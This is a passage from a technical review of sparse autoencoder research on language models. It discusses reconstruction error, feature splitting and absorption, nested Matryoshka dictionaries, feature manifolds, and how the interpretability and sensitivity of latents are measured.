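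The residual-stream reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7. Neither shrinkage nor a build-up of related errors over a passage explained the difference. When Gurnee changed the activation at only one position, which rules out such a build-up, the residual-stream ratio stayed above 2 at the affected token. He also compared single reconstructions with 500 random points each. Some changed the predictions about as much as a typical random point, and others changed them far more. The most affected tokens had no obvious pattern, and common tokens were affected as much as rare ones.

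Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors, so reducing the reconstruction error further might not make them more faithful. One of several more favourable explanations from readers of his post was that later layers read the activation along particular directions and are unaffected by small disturbances. A random error is almost perpendicular to these directions, whereas an SAE that has nearly learned the right ones will make its errors along them, where they do the most damage. Large effects would then suggest that the SAE's directions matter to the model. Gurnee replied that if this were true, nearly every reconstruction should do unusual damage, but many did not.

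Another suggestion was that random errors are an unfair comparison because activations do not vary equally in all directions. If later layers responded to only 50 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, a random error would have on average 6.5% of its squared length in those 50, and the rest would have no effect on those layers. An error made of pieces of real activations could have much more of its squared length in those dimensions.

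Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested this explanation in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They generated artificial activations with the same mean, variances and correlations as real ones, and moved the original activation along the difference between two of them. An earlier comparison had moved it towards a single other activation, which does damage by itself because it partly subtracts the original. Most of the gap closed with the new baseline. The SAE errors did almost the same damage as the baseline at layer 6, but the agreement varied considerably at other layers.

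I think this answers the criticism that SAE errors are unusually harmful, at least for GPT-2 small, but the reconstructions still change the model's predictions just as much. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) suggests that real activations have structure beyond the latents that make them up. Changes to a real activation barely affect the model's output until they reach a certain size. Artificial activations assembled from latents lacked this stable region, even when they matched the statistics and geometry of the latents in real ones.

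### Whether the residual is growing

For a fixed subject model and sparsity, the residual shrinks as a share of variance when the dictionary widens. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied, the nonlinear error stays about the same, so it makes up a growing fraction of the residual. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on the GPT-4 series, the residual grew with the size of the subject model when width and $k$ were fixed. Whether it grows in practice depends on how quickly researchers widen their dictionaries relative to the growth of the models they study.

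For a single subject model, the autoencoder's absolute squared error is proportional to its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), because the variance of the model's activations is fixed. Absolute errors can't be compared directly across models, because their activations differ in norm and dimension.

No published analysis seems to split SAE error into linear and nonlinear parts for a subject model above 9 billion parameters. *Resurrecting the Salmon* repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 9B in 2025. Its medical SAEs left a smaller error than *Gemma Scope*'s SAEs, and less of that error was linearly predictable. This fits the idea that training on a narrow subject mainly reduces the number of missing features. But the wider medical SAEs also had a higher L0, which rose from 20 to about 650, so they cannot show whether nonlinear error stays constant when only width changes.

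Delisle and Tan (2026) studied ten models, including Llama 3.1 70B, but found the largest residual outside the dominant direction in a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B. Their dictionaries widened with the dimension of the activations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of model size. Massive activations also cause part of the residual. On tokens with massive activations in three of the models, about 63 of the SAE's 64 active latents were partly aligned with the dominant direction, which left almost none for the rest of the activation. This problem has little effect on the measurements by Engels and colleagues, because total error and error outside the dominant direction are nearly equal for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope.

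It is harder to establish whether the loss of capability is growing. Gao and colleagues' compute-equivalent figure for GPT-4 is a single measurement, and there seems to be no comparable series across model sizes. If a larger model's SAE also scored 10%, the missing 90% would represent more training compute than it did for GPT-4.

Researchers also can't infer the loss of capability from the unexplained variance. *ReSAE* (2026) removes a linearly predictable part of each activation, trains SAEs on the rest, and then adds that part back. On Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained 78% to 86% of the variance, compared with 82% to 90% for ordinary SAEs. But they harmed the model's predictions less when the researchers replaced the activations at several layers at once with SAE reconstructions. The same pattern appeared on Gemma 2 9B.

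## Concepts split, absorbed or spread over many latents

A wider dictionary can add concepts that a narrower one lacks, or finer versions of concepts the narrower one already has. Both lower the reconstruction error, so the scaling laws cannot distinguish between them. If most of the new latents represent finer versions of old concepts, the dictionary gains little coverage and can even lose general concepts that the narrower one had.

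### One latent becomes several

Feature splitting occurs when a wider dictionary replaces one latent from a narrower dictionary with several more specific ones that have similar directions. Templeton and colleagues found a clear case in Claude 3 Sonnet. San Francisco has one latent in their dictionary of 1 million latents, two in the dictionary of 4 million, and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million.

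Some splits do no harm. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two latents for the letter L in a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents. One fires on tokens that start with a lowercase l, the other on tokens that start with a capital. Researchers can use both to find all the L tokens, or use the second alone to pick out the capitals better than a single L latent would.

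A split is a bigger problem when no latent for the general concept remains. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of punctuation. If latents for commas, full stops and question marks replace the general latent, no latent represents punctuation as a whole, even if the model uses that concept. The general direction survives only as a component that the specific decoder directions share. Researchers can easily reassemble punctuation because the list of marks is short and well known. They have no such list for deception, so they could not tell whether a collection of specific latents covered all of it.

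### Latents with holes

Feature absorption is harder to notice than splitting because the general latent still exists and looks correct. But it fails to fire in some cases where a more specific latent fires instead. Chanin and colleagues studied this with a first-letter spelling task, where the right answer is known for every word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. For each letter, they also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activation directly, and looked for the latent that best matched the probe.

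In an SAE for layer 3, one latent appeared to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean that it fired on every such word and nothing else. But it did not fire on "short", although the model could spell the word and a probe for words starting with S classified it correctly. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. This latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

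Switching off the "short" latent harmed the model's answer far more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe, switching it off had no significant effect. The information that "short" starts with S therefore passed through a latent that most people would describe as detecting only the word "short".

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

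Let $f_1$ be the feature "starts with S" and $f_2$ the feature "short", two perpendicular directions of length one. The word "short" then has the activation $f_1+f_2$. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of SAEs with two latents, whose encoder directions $w$ and decoder directions $d$ depend on a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

$$w_1 = f_1-\delta f_2,\quad d_1=f_1,\qquad w_2=f_2,\quad d_2=f_2+\delta f_1$$

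At $\delta=0$ each latent matches one feature. At $\delta=1$ the presence of "short" cancels the general latent's input, and the specific latent's decoder supplies both directions. In between, the two latents fire on "short" at strengths $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2+\delta f_1) = f_1+f_2$$

The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, so absorption does not change the reconstruction error. The sum of the strengths is $2-\delta$, so the L1 penalty is lowest at full absorption. This calculation allows $d_2$ to grow longer than one. If the SAE fixes its length at one, the specific latent must fire at $\sqrt{2}$ under full absorption. The sum then falls from 2 to 1.41 rather than to 1, so absorption still lowers the penalty. In a TopK SAE, absorption frees one of the $k$ places for another latent.

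The saving grows with the number of specific latents. We can see this by counting how often the general latent and the word latents fire in total on 1,000 tokens that start with S, 20 of which are "short".

| Word latents in the dictionary | Tokens they cover | Total firings without absorption | Total firings with absorption | Tokens where "starts with S" still fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
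| "short" | 20 | 1,020 | 1,000 | 980 |
| 200 common words | 700 | 1,700 | 1,000 | 300 |

In the last row, the general latent fails to fire on 70% of the tokens it should, but every token it fires on starts with S. Finding absorption therefore requires examples where a latent should have fired but did not, since examples where it fired cannot reveal it.

Real features rarely form a perfect hierarchy, and their strengths vary. Chanin and colleagues tested the effects of both by training small SAEs on artificial data with four features. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them exactly. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the general feature's latent did not fire on tokens with both. When the specific feature occurred alone 5% of the time, the general latent still fired on tokens with both features, but at 0.67 instead of 1. In a run where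 the general feature's strength varied, the latent fired at 0.22 when both features had a strength of 1, and not at all when the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75. They call this weakened firing partial absorption.

### How often it happens

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues first find the main latents that detect a letter. They then look for words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of these latents. A word counts as absorbed if one other latent, whose direction aligns at least slightly with the probe's, affects the model's answer much more than any other latent. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. It leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the feature together, so the researchers think it is probably an underestimate.

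Among *Gemma Scope* SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents, the absorption rate was higher in the wider dictionaries and at lower L0, with no clear pattern across layers. The test stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the first-letter information to the position where the model answers. The team also found absorption in L1 and TopK SAEs it trained on two other small models.

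Raising the L0 only partly solves the problem. First-letter latents in low-L0 dictionaries seldom fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, while those in high-L0 dictionaries had fewer misses and more false firings. The best balance came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but no SAE matched the probe.

Spelling may be an extreme case of absorption, because every word has a first letter and a dictionary full of word latents gives each letter hundreds of possible absorbers. Later work such as *Tree SAE* (2026) still measures absorption on the same task, so the rates for other kinds of concept are less certain. Bussmann and colleagues found absorption outside spelling, in a four-layer model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and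 Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents.

### New information or old information re-expressed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) estimated how much of a wider dictionary is new by "stitching", or moving latents from one SAE into another. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two from *Gemma Scope*.

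Suppose an activation contains a feature $f$ at strength 1. If the narrow SAE has no latent for $f$, adding one from the wide SAE removes a squared error of 1. If the narrow SAE already has one, the two latents together reconstruct $2f$, which creates a squared error of 1. So a latent is novel if adding it lowers the error. If the error rises, the latent re-expresses something the narrow SAE already had, and researchers can replace its counterparts in the narrow SAE with it.

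Testing every combination would take too much computation, so in the GPT-2 dictionaries Leask and colleagues counted a latent as novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the narrower dictionary. This test predicts a latent's effect on error fairly well, but it is loose, because a latent just under the threshold has almost half its squared length along an existing direction.

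By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) in one dictionary were novel compared with the 768-latent one. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the narrower dictionary has no similar latent. On tokens where that latent is active, the narrower SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the wider SAE's was 0.29 higher. Bussmann and colleagues give a lower figure in their summary of this work, where a third of latents are novel after the dictionary doubles in size.

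Both figures are more encouraging than they look, because a dictionary twice as wide needs about half its latents to cover the old concepts again, even if no concept splits. Doubling from 768 to 1,536 adds 768 latents, so if 657 are novel, only about 111 of the added latents re-express old information. If a third of the 1,536 were novel, the number would be 256. However, these dictionaries are tiny, and GPT-2 small surely represents many more common concepts than they can hold. The novel share could be much lower at a million latents.

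Re-expression still has a measurable effect. When Leask and colleagues moved step by step from a narrow SAE to a wider one, adding novel latents raised the L0, while replacing existing latents with similar ones from the wider SAE lowered it on average. Both steps reduced the reconstruction error. The wider SAE represents the old information with fewer active latents, which its training rewards.

### Latents made of other latents

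Some latents in the wider dictionaries resembled several latents in the narrower ones, which splitting does not explain. Leask and colleagues attribute this to composition. A dictionary can describe three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of which fire on a blue square. With nine latents, it can give each combination its own latent, so only one fires. The nine-latent dictionary is sparser, but it adds no information and hides that colour and shape are independent. A hundred colours and a hundred shapes need 200 separate latents or 10,000 combined ones, so composition could fill a very wide dictionary.

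To break latents into parts, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. They trained it on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary, and it represented each direction with about four of its 2,304 latents. The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Absorption predicts the capital-E part, because a latent that has absorbed "starts with E" must include that direction in its decoder.

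Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so a list of parts leaves out much of what distinguishes one latent from another.

A model can also use a direction as a unit even when the direction has recognisable parts. For example, it might have a dedicated Einstein feature that lies near its features for physics and Germany because the same later computations are useful for all of them. The decomposition would look the same as if the model had only combined those parts. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would have to intervene on the model, such as by removing only the "German" part and checking whether anything specific to Einstein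 changes.

### Whether any width is the right one

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members have no smaller parts). They argue that SAEs of any width fail to find a canonical set. Narrow SAEs are incomplete because wider ones contain novel latents, and wide SAEs are not atomic because their latents decompose into combinations of simpler ones.

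The incompleteness of narrow dictionaries is weak evidence for this conclusion, because any dictionary smaller than the number of features must leave some out, even if a canonical set exists. The decompositions are stronger evidence, because they suggest that widening a dictionary makes it more complete but also mixes its concepts together. However, they come from small dictionaries for small models, and Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist at all. The SAEs were also trained with the usual sparsity objective, and a different objective might extend a dictionary without merging or absorbing the concepts it already has.

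They advise trying several widths and choosing one for the task. This is reasonable when researchers can score the results against known labels. It helps less when they are searching a model for concepts that nobody has labelled, because they then have no score for comparing widths.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are the main attempt to keep general and specific latents in one dictionary. In Bussmann and colleagues' version for Gemma 2 2B, the first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the activation on their own. So must the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all 65,536. Training minimises the sum of the five errors:

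$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $\mathcal{L}_{aux}$ is the usual auxiliary loss for reviving dead latents, with weight $\alpha$.

The example of "short" shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent is in the last group. On the activation $f_1+f_2$, each of the four smaller dictionaries can reconstruct $f_1$ and has a squared error of 1 from the missing $f_2$. If the general latent is inactive, they reconstruct nothing and each has an error of 2. Absorption now adds 4 to the loss and uses one fewer active latent. Nesting does not discourage absorption when both latents belong to the same group, because no smaller dictionary then contains one without the other.

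On the spelling task, at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, a standard design that fixes the average number of active latents instead of the number on each token. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter on average, and the BatchTopK SAE needed three. The Matryoshka SAE's decoder directions also overlapped less, which suggests less composition. In the model trained on children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue, and its general latent for female names still fired on both.

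The Matryoshka SAE's reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance compared with 72% for the BatchTopK SAE at the same L0. Its five nested losses also made training take about 50% longer. The language model's loss with the SAE spliced in was comparable, especially at higher L0. As Bussmann and colleagues widened the dictionaries from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, the Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost all their measures, while other designs often got worse. They conclude that the problems come from the training objective and are not fundamental to SAEs. The absorption results support that view, but Anthropic's largest dictionary has more than 500 times as many latents as the largest they tested.

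Nesting also creates a problem because the inner dictionaries are narrow, and *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that narrow SAEs mix correlated features together. When features form a hierarchy, this hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, whereas absorption subtracts it. Changing the weights of the nested losses can therefore reduce one error at the expense of the other. A multiplier of around 0.75, compounded across the levels, did better on several measures than equal weights or an ordinary SAE.

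Other researchers also consider the problem unsolved. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee the same useful latents in every training run or at every sparsity level. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) tested current SAE methods on visual data and found that absorption still damages the concept hierarchies. It distinguishes all-or-nothing absorption from a soft, continuous form. The spelling metric counts a word only when the general latents do not activate at all, so a rate of 0.05 does not rule out widespread weakening of their activations, of the kind Chanin and colleagues saw in their artificial data.

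### Concepts that form a curve

A model may represent continuous concepts along curves and surfaces called feature manifolds. An SAE can also use extra latents on these manifolds, because it can always place them closer together. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath ask whether a few common manifolds could use up most of a wide dictionary.

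In a first experiment, SAEs were trained on points from a circle. Four latents are enough to describe every point, because two perpendicular axes cover the circle and each axis needs two latents, since a latent cannot fire negatively. Yet the training loss kept falling slightly as more latents were added, and levelled off only after dozens. With more latents, each fired on a shorter arc of the circle, a pattern called tiling the manifold.

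Their model treats SAE training as a problem of allocating latents. Feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens and receives $n_i$ of the $N$ latents. Its loss when present is $L_i(n_i)$, and training minimises the total:

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Adding up the losses this way assumes that each latent represents only one feature and that the features occupy orthogonal subspaces. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that absorption and superposition violate these assumptions.

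If every feature is simply present or absent, one latent captures it and further latents are useless. The best allocation then gives one latent to each of the $N$ most common features, so a dictionary twice as wide finds twice as many. A manifold changes this because its loss keeps falling with every latent it receives. The model uses two power laws:

$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad L(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$$

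The exponent $\alpha$ measures how quickly features become rarer down the list, and $\beta$ measures how quickly extra latents reduce the loss on a single manifold. When $\beta$ is small, each extra latent reduces the loss only a little, but the loss keeps falling as many more are added.

For example, if a manifold is present on 10% of tokens and $\beta=0.05$, the latent after the $n$-th reduces the total loss by about $0.1\times0.05\,n^{-1.05}$. A latent for a simple feature that occurs once in a million tokens reduces it by at most $10^{-6}$, so learning that feature becomes worthwhile only after the manifold has about 3,300 latents. For a feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens, the manifold must first have about 270,000 latents.

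When every feature follows the same loss curve, the best allocation gives the $i$-th feature a number of latents $n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$. The behavior of very wide dictionaries depends on whether $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is larger.

| | Features found | Total loss | What most added latents do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha<\beta$ | proportional to $N$ | $N^{-\alpha}$ | keep pace with rarer features |
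| $\beta<\alpha$ | proportional to $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ | $N^{-\beta}$ | tile common manifolds more finely |

With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, the number of features found grows as $N^{0.7}$. A dictionary ten times as wide finds five times as many features, and one a hundred times as wide finds 25 times as many. The missed rare features remain in the dark matter. The loss still follows a smooth power law in both cases, so a scaling curve alone would not show that features are being missed.

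A single manifold can take up most of an SAE's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed one latent. With $\beta$ far below $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

### Which case applies to real models

Michaud and colleagues do not settle this, because nobody knows either exponent for a real model. To estimate $\beta$, they trained SAEs on artificial spheres. When all points were the same distance from the centre, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents for spheres of six to eight dimensions, and $\beta$ was about 0.05. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis.

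A likely reason is that a latent fires when the dot product of the activation and the latent's encoder direction passes a threshold. If every point has length 1, a high threshold selects a narrow range of angles. If lengths vary, a point of length 2 at 60 degrees to the encoder direction gives the same dot product as a point of length 1 directly along it, so the threshold no longer isolates a small region. Varying lengths may be more realistic, since features can be present more or less intensely. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread makes this scaling with intensity a condition for calling a multidimensional feature linear. Michaud and colleagues consider the result the strongest argument that manifolds do not harm SAE scaling.

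Their evidence on $\alpha$ is weaker. They ranked the latents of two *Gemma Scope* SAEs by how often they fire and found that frequency fell as rank to the power −0.74 in one and −0.57 in the other. They take this to suggest an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7, well above 0.05, which would point to heavy tiling. But in their model frequency falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so those slopes correspond to an $\alpha$ of about −0.26 and −0.43. Negative values lie outside the model's range and, if anything, point towards the harmless case. They also warn that absorption, composition and tiling can all make latents fire at different rates from the underlying features.

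The frequency threshold that Templeton and colleagues measured in Claude 3 Sonnet also does not show whether $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is smaller. In the theoretical model, the rarest feature that a dictionary finds has a frequency proportional to $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$ when $\alpha$ is smaller and $N^{-(1+\beta)}$ when $\beta$ is smaller. The measured threshold fell roughly as $1/N$, with $N$ counting live latents, which fits either case if the smaller exponent is close to zero.

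The decoder directions provide more direct evidence. A thousand latents on one circle would lie about a third of a degree apart, with cosine similarities between neighbours almost exactly 1. Michaud and colleagues found no large group of such near-duplicates in *Gemma Scope* SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, and in the one they examined, those neighbours were all dead. This makes massive tiling of simple curves unlikely in these dictionaries. The evidence is weaker for manifolds with many dimensions, where the same number of latents would lie further apart.

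Milder tiling does seem to occur. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved representations of age, temperature, colour and days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving the activation from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday changed the model's output smoothly, so the curves are not just a by-product of plotting. An SAE could capture such a curve with a small group of latents that always fire together, or with many latents that each cover a short stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution, with more latents than needed on some stretches.

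On this account, the SAE preserves the shape of the concept but spreads it over latents that are hard to interpret individually. Bhalla and colleagues therefore search for groups of latents that tend to fire together or to fire only when the others don't. The method recovered the known manifolds in artificial data and found known and new ones in real SAEs. Bhalla and colleagues still call such searches unreliable, because many latents also respond to other things.

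## Whether latents stay interpretable in larger dictionaries

A latent can look clear from the passages it fires on and still miss much of the text its description covers. Its *precision* is the share of its firings that fit the description, and its *sensitivity* is the share of text fitting the description that it fires on. In the spelling example, when 200 common words had their own latents, the "starts with S" latent had 100% precision and 30% sensitivity. Most interpretability scores mainly measure precision. As dictionaries widen, these scores tend to rise while sensitivity falls.

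### Scoring a description

The oldest way to test whether a latent is interpretable is for a person to read passages where it fires and judge whether one idea explains them. Nobody can do this for millions of latents. In 2023, OpenAI researchers automated the test for neurons with a method called simulation scoring. A language model writes a description of the neuron from example passages, then uses the description to guess how strongly the neuron fires on each token of new text. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the actual strengths.

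Simulation is expensive because the model must make a prediction for every token. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, proposed cheaper tests in 2024. In one of them, detection, the model predicts only whether a latent fires somewhere in a passage. EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own, using Llama 3.1.

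For each latent, EleutherAI picked 50 passages where it fires, five from each tenth of its range of strengths, and 20 random passages where it doesn't. Suppose the judge, given only the description, recognises 40 of the 50 and wrongly accepts 2 of the 20. The score averages its success rates on the two groups:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{40}{50}+\tfrac{18}{20}\right) = 0.85$$

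A judge that accepted everything would be right on 50 of the 70 passages, or 71%, but its balanced accuracy would be only 0.5.

A bad description can still get a perfect score. Gao and colleagues give the example of a unit that fires on "stop" in "don't stop" and "can't stop". If the description is just "the word *stop*", the judge accepts all 50 firing passages. It also rejects the 20 random ones if none of them contains the word, so the score is 1.0. If the 20 passages were about bus stops and stop signs instead, the judge would accept those too, and the score would drop to 0.5. (Both teams grade the description as a predictor of the latent. What they call recall is therefore the latent's precision as defined here, and what they call precision is its sensitivity.)

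Gao and colleagues warn that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. A random passage is very unlikely to resemble the narrow pattern that a rare latent fires on, so rejecting it takes little understanding. If detection scores rise with dictionary width, part of the rise could come from the test becoming easier.

EleutherAI also tried harder tests. In fuzzing, a judge sees a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether the latent fires on those tokens, but the judge could not recognise incorrect marks. In generation scoring, a model writes ten passages from the description, and the score is the number that make the latent fire. A significant fraction of the descriptions did not lead to passages that made the latent fire. The descriptions may have left out necessary context, or the model may have written poor examples.

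### Why the strongest examples flatter a latent

Templeton and colleagues measured precision, which they call specificity, for four latents from Claude 3 Sonnet: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. They chose these latents because the meanings seemed straightforward. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model in the same family, rated about 1,000 firings of each latent from 0 (the description is irrelevant to the passage) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the text that activates the latent).

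Strong firings fitted the descriptions very well, and weaker ones less well. The bridge latent's strongest firings were nearly all on references to the bridge, while its weaker ones included references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The researchers suggest that firing strength may represent the model's confidence or closeness to the central concept, that overlapping directions may interfere with one another, or that the description may be slightly wrong.

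*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader's notes on the paper, warns that naming a latent after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. According to these notes, most of the time the bridge latent fires, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. This is compatible with the ratings, because a latent can have many more weak firings than strong ones. Suppose a latent fires at strength 10 on 100 tokens, 98 of which fit its description, and at strength 1 on 900 tokens, 90 of which fit. Its top 20 examples probably all fit, but its precision is only 19%. Weighting each firing by its strength raises the precision to 56%.

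Templeton and colleagues are not very concerned about the weak firings, because the strong ones affect the model's behaviour most. They also found that setting weak firings to zero can raise specificity without adding much reconstruction error. These are reasonable grounds for treating the latent as a part of the model, but they are less help to someone trying to interpret a weak firing on a new passage.

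The choice of examples also affects the description. When EleutherAI's model was given only a latent's strongest firings, it wrote descriptions that were too narrow and scored worse than those it wrote from a sample of all firings.

Researchers can correct a description of a latent by writing their own test cases. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that fired on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar errors in C and Scheme. It did not fire on a misspelling in English prose, so it was not a general typo detector. It also fired on division by zero and invalid function inputs, and they concluded that it represents a broad variety of code errors. They did not show that it fires on every code error, and they suspect that many other latents represent particular kinds of code error.

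Sensitivity was harder for them to measure because they had no unbiased way to produce text about a concept. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent in every language. But these sentences are very central examples of the concept, so a latent that fails to activate on many less typical ones could still pass.

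### Latents compared with neurons

Templeton's team also tested latents that it had not selected for clarity. Claude 3 Opus described 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, then used the descriptions to predict their activity on new text. The latents were significantly more interpretable on average and scored higher on the specificity scale. The researchers also inspected 50 of each by hand and again found the latents more interpretable, since the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

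In a random sample from the dictionary of 1 million latents, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer, so most were not simply copies of neurons. This is good evidence that SAEs found units in a commercial model that are more readable than its neurons. But a comparison with neurons cannot show whether latents from a dictionary of 34 million are as readable as those from a dictionary of 1 million.

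### OpenAI's measures of latent quality

Gao and colleagues did compare widths, mostly on GPT-2 small, using three measures of the latents themselves.

The first metric measures how well simple token patterns describe a latent. For a passage where the latent fires, an algorithm finds the shortest ending that still activates the latent at least half as strongly. It then replaces tokens one at a time with padding to see which ones matter. The resulting pattern might be "don't", then any word, then "stop". The algorithm builds each description from up to 16 firings and tests it on up to 16 more.

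The second, probe loss, checks whether the dictionary contains concepts that the researchers expected to find. They assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment or language. For each task they fitted a simple classifier to every latent separately and kept the lowest loss:

$$\min_{i,w,b}\ \mathbb{E}\left[-y\log\sigma(wz_i+b)-(1-y)\log\left(1-\sigma(wz_i+b)\right)\right]$$

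Here $y$ is the correct label (1 or 0), $z_i$ is latent $i$'s value before the TopK step, and $\sigma$ turns the classifier's output into a probability. The final measure is this loss averaged over the tasks.

The third, ablation sparsity, measures how many of the model's token scores change when a researcher switches off one latent. Gao and colleagues collected the changes for every token in the vocabulary, over 16 positions in the text, into one vector. They then divided the sum of the absolute changes by the vector's length and squared the result. If $m$ scores change by the same amount $a$ and the rest don't change, this gives

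$$\left(\frac{ma}{\sqrt{m}\,a}\right)^2 = m$$

so the measure acts as an effective count of the affected scores. Switching off a latent affected 10% to 14% of them, compared with 60% for a single number in the residual stream. Since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, 10% is still about 80,000 scores over the 16 positions.

| Measure | Effect of a wider dictionary | Effect of more active latents | At 512 active latents |
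|---|---|---|---|
| Token-pattern descriptions | better | worse | very dense latents become trivial to describe |
| Probe loss | better | better at first | worse |
| Ablation sparsity | better | better at first | worse |

The downturn at 512 coincides with the spread of dense latents in these SAEs. Below that point, having more active latents makes token patterns fit worse but makes it more likely that one latent matches a known concept.

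The improvements with width call for caution because the probe measure keeps the best latent for each task, and a wider dictionary has more candidates. Token patterns also describe narrow latents more easily, so a dictionary that replaces a "punctuation" latent with separate latents for "commas" and "full stops" could score better without a researcher learning anything new from it. Gao and colleagues call the probe measure quite noisy and note that their pattern descriptions can capture only very simple behaviour.

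### Sensitivity falls as dictionaries widen

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested the sensitivity of latents without relying on written descriptions. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages on which a latent fires and asked it to write ten similar ones. For a latent that fires on "watermelon", the new passages might be about a watermelon sorbet recipe or a watermelon-eating contest. Sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which the latent fires. Adding an automatically generated description of the latent to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate it, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

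The first SAE examined was a *Gemma Scope* SAE with a million latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most latents scored well. But of the 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. The correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24.

The language model may have written bad examples, so human annotators compared its passages with real ones without knowing the source of each. They rated 79% of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate an apparently interpretable latent as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

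A latent might still follow a rule too subtle for the annotators to see, as Templeton and colleagues suggested. Such a latent isn't defective, but anyone who reads its examples will expect it to fire where it doesn't.

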